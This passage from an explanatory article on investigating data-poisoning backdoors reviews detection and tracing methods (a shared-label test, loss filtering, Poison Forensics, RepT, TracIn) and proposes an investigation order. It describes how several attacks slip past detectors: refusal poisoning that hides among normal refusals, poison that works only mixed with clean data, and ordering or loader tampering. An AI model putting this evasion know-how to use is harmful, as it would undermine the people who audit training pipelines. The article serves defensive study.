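The paper proves that if both datasets are clean and independent, the probability of finding no shared label is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^2$, or 9.75% for a threshold of 0.05. An effective backdoor, however, always leaves the models without a shared label. This follows almost directly from the paper's definition of "effective", which requires the clean data to rule out the attacker's label and the poisoned data to rule out every other label. The guarantee holds however much computing power the attacker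 has, but it doesn't cover attacks that don't meet that definition.

The test also requires labelled data with a fixed set of classes. It assumes that the clean data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so it is unsuitable for investigating an ordering attack.

Esfandiari and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 and in GTSRB, a collection of German road signs, by adding a small patch to some images. They then tested 500 new images with the patch and 500 without it. The table gives their results for a threshold of 0.05.

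| Dataset and share poisoned | Backdoor success | Patched images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB, 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB, 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |

The software picked new images to poison in every epoch, so the total number of poisoned images was probably larger than these percentages suggest. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised the share of missed images in the last row to 14.3%.

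They also tried Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes tiny changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. The attack worked in 35 of 100 trials. The test missed 9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones.

These are good results, but the test had two advantages that an investigator may lack. First, the clean dataset was an unpoisoned copy of the suspicious one, and anyone who has such a copy can find every altered file by comparing hashes. The test would be more useful for checking a new delivery from a source that was once clean, but the experiments did not try this. Second, the patched test images already contained the trigger. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger would have to run the test on the suspicious dataset's own images and hope that the poisoned ones stand out.

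### Poison with an ordinary loss

Filtering by loss does not require a clean dataset. Like outlier removal in tabular data, it assumes that poisoned examples look unusual. A model should learn genuine examples first, so examples that still have a high loss early in training are suspect.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested loss-based filtering against an attack that teaches a language model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the 5,000 examples with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about what discarding 5,000 at random would remove (50%, give or take five percentage points). The poisoned share of the remaining data rose slightly, to 1.04%.

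The poison did not stand out because the model had already learned to refuse dangerous requests. A poisoned answer such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" was therefore easy to predict. Al Mamun and colleagues support this explanation with a formula for the smallest change to a model's output probabilities that makes it refuse with probability $\alpha$, if it previously refused with probability $p$:

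$$D(\alpha\,\|\,p) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

Suppose the attacker wants the model to refuse 90% of the time. If the model already refuses 5% of such questions, the change is about 2.4. If the attacker instead wants a new answer that the model would give once in 100,000 tries, the change is at least 10. This argument assumes the model is already more likely to refuse than to give the new answer. In a comparison on 100 prompts, learning to refuse produced a lower training loss and smaller parameter changes than learning new answers.

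The filtering result comes from one model and one kind of attack, and loss may still expose poison to which the model assigns low probability, such as random characters. However, two detectors that examine a model's internal activity also did poorly on refusals. They were at least 98% accurate on ordinary backdoors but scored between 5% and 13% on this attack.

Scoring examples one at a time can also miss poisoned examples that work only in combination with clean ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor alone but reliably create one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the clean examples help the model learn that the trigger distinguishes the poisoned ones. An investigator who trains a model only on the suspicious examples may therefore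 see nothing wrong and mistakenly clear them. A better experiment is to remove them from the full dataset and retrain.

### From one failure to the examples behind it

When a model has already misbehaved, investigators know what kind of behaviour to look for. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, showed how to trace one wrong answer back to the training examples that caused it. For the stop sign with the sticker, the method works like this:

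1. For each training photograph, calculate how the model's last layer would have to change for the model to "know nothing" about the photograph and give every class the same probability. Photographs that taught the model similar things should produce similar changes.
2. Use these changes to sort the photographs into two clusters.
3. Make the model forget one cluster. Instead of retraining from the beginning, fine-tune the model to give equal probabilities for photographs in that cluster and its usual answers for the rest.
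4. Show the altered model the stop sign again. If it is at least as confident as before that the sign is a speed limit, the forgotten cluster was innocent, and the investigator sets it aside. If neither cluster passes this test in the first round, poisoning probably didn't cause the failure.
5. Split the remaining photographs and repeat until no more clusters prove innocent. The photographs that are left are the suspected poison.

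In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the average loss on the attacker's answer was 0.09, or about 91% confidence. Forgetting an unpoisoned cluster reduced the loss to 0.02, or about 98% confidence, while forgetting the poison raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1%. This backdoor took about three rounds to trace, compared with about eleven for a clean-label attack on the same dataset.

Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 failures each. Precision, the share of flagged examples that really were poisoned, was between 98.4% and 99.8%. Recall, the share of the poison that the method found, was between 96.8% and 99.9%. Tracing took between two minutes and three and a half hours. An older method that estimates the effect of each example separately scored below 69% on both measures for a simple backdoor. When attackers tried to disguise their poison,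 their attacks became much less successful and precision stayed above 94%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models were image classifiers and a malware detector, and the image backdoors used 10% poison by default, far more than anyone could put into a web-scale dataset. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* to identify malicious participants when many participants train a model together.

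The method also distinguished poisoning from other failures. When Shan and colleagues tested it on ordinary mistakes and on inputs that an attacker had altered only after training, it never attributed the failure to the training data. But they warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone designs a failure to make an innocent supplier look guilty. They recommend against assigning blame without reliable provenance records and a human review.

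### Tracing a language model's answer

RepT, a method described in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), traces language models' answers to fine-tuning data. For a bad answer and for every training example, it combines the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the gradient at the start of the answer, which indicates how that state would have to change to produce the answer. It then ranks the training examples by how similar their combinations are to the bad answer's.

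RepT, a method that ranks training examples to find poisoned ones, was tested on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 250 of which contained a trigger. More than 99% of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were poisoned, compared with 4% to 8% for older methods based on the gradients of the model's parameters. Chance alone would give 5%. When the poison consisted of 100 factual errors among 1,000 examples, such as "Na" as the symbol for silver, RepT's accuracy was 88% to 98%, and it could also highlight the incorrect word within an example. On a model with 70 billion parameters, finding harmful examples took about five hours.

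The backdoor test was easy in one respect, because only the poisoned examples contained the trigger. Most of the same researchers ran a harder test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions and put the trigger in clean examples too. The trigger caused wrong answers only in certain contexts. They measured detection accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random ranking scored about 0.1.

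| Ranking method | What the investigator measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal states | Nothing specific | 0.49 |
| TracIn | Loss on the whole response | 0.48 |
| TracIn | Loss on the explanation | 0.10 |
| TracIn | Model's raw score for the answer it chose | 0.87 |

TracIn estimates how training on each example changed the model's behaviour at several saved checkpoints. It worked well only when the investigator measured the exact part of the response that the attacker wanted to control. Three other gradient methods scored no higher than 0.22 with any measure. Ranking by similarity flagged more of the harmless examples with triggers than random selection did. The main comparison did not include RepT, so its performance on this harder task is unknown.

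Removing the 10% of examples that the best method ranked highest, then retraining, reduced the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. This is stronger evidence than the ranking because it shows the attack depended on those examples. But both studies traced fine-tuning data that was 5% to 10% poisoned, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well the methods would work on pre-training data.

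### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It finds about 238 of the poisoned documents but also flags about 100,000 clean ones. The share of flagged documents that are actually poisoned is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 250}{0.95 \times 250 + 0.001 \times 99{,}999{,}750} \approx 0.24\%$$

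or about one in 420. At one minute per document, a reviewer working 40 hours a week would need about ten months to check them all. In a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples with the same 250 poisoned ones, the same detector would flag only about five clean examples, and 98% of its flags would be right.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 420,000 for half the flags in the large corpus to be correct. A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to 69%, but only if the two made mistakes independently, which they probably wouldn't if they looked for similar signs.

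The detector could still be useful for cleaning the corpus. Deleting everything it flagged would remove only 0.1% of the data and leave 12 or 13 poisoned documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 were too few to create a simple backdoor. A flag is therefore a reasonable basis for excluding a document, but very weak evidence against its author.

### When the stored examples are innocent

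Tracing by example fails if the attacker changed only the order of the data or the code that ran during training. Shan and colleagues exclude ordering attacks from the threats their method covers. A ranking method such as RepT is riskier in these cases because it always puts some examples at the top. If a malicious loader used ordinary photographs to imitate the gradient of a poisoned batch, the ranking might lead investigators to suspect the drivers who took them. If a malicious loss function added the stickers in memory, the stored dataset contains no photograph with a sticker.

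Investigators then have to compare logs, replay segments of the run with trusted code, or retrain the model. They can first retrain on the same data with an independent shuffle and their own augmentation and loss code. If the failure returns, the cause is probably in the data or the starting model. If it disappears, they can retrain with the same trusted code but the original logged order. If the failure then returns, that suggests the order caused it. Otherwise, the results suggest a problem in the original code, or a loader that delivered a different order from the one it logged.

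Retraining once is not enough, because poison doesn't work every time. If an attack succeeds in 35% of runs, as Witches' Brew did in the trials by Esfandiari and colleagues, investigators who retrain once would wrongly clear the data 65% of the time. Seven runs would reduce this risk to about 5%. For a large language model, even one full run may cost too much, so investigators would have to rely mainly on logs and replay.

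### The order of an investigation

None of these studies tested a complete investigation. A sensible order is to do the cheap checks first and rule out tampering with the pipeline before blaming anyone's data:

1. **Reproduce the failure.** Save the evidence, run the same input again, and compare the hash of the deployed model with that of the final checkpoint. A mismatch means that someone replaced or altered the model after training.
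2. **Rule out a bad input or an ordinary mistake.** View the input at the size the model receives, remove suspicious details such as the sticker, and try similar inputs. A repeatable effect from one detail suggests a backdoor but doesn't prove that there is one.
3. **Test the starting model.** If the company fine-tuned a downloaded model that already fails in the same way, the company's own data may be innocent.
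4. **Check the records.** Compare the hashes of the data and libraries, regenerate the shuffle from its seed, and compare it with the order in which the model received the examples.
5. **Check the transformations.** Run a sample of the stored data through an independent version of each step and compare the results.
6. **Replay part of the training.** Use trusted code, and start with the segments between the last checkpoint without the failure and the first one with it.
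7. **Trace the failure to examples.** Look at the highest-ranked examples both as they arrived and as the model received them, and check whether they share a source.
8. **Retrain.** Remove the suspected examples from the full dataset and see whether the failure disappears. Removing the same number of random examples in a separate run gives a fair comparison. If no examples stand out, retrain on all the data with an independent shuffle.

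If the evidence at step 7 points to a particular supplier, the company can stop using that supplier's data immediately, but it should wait for the result of step 8 before accusing anyone.
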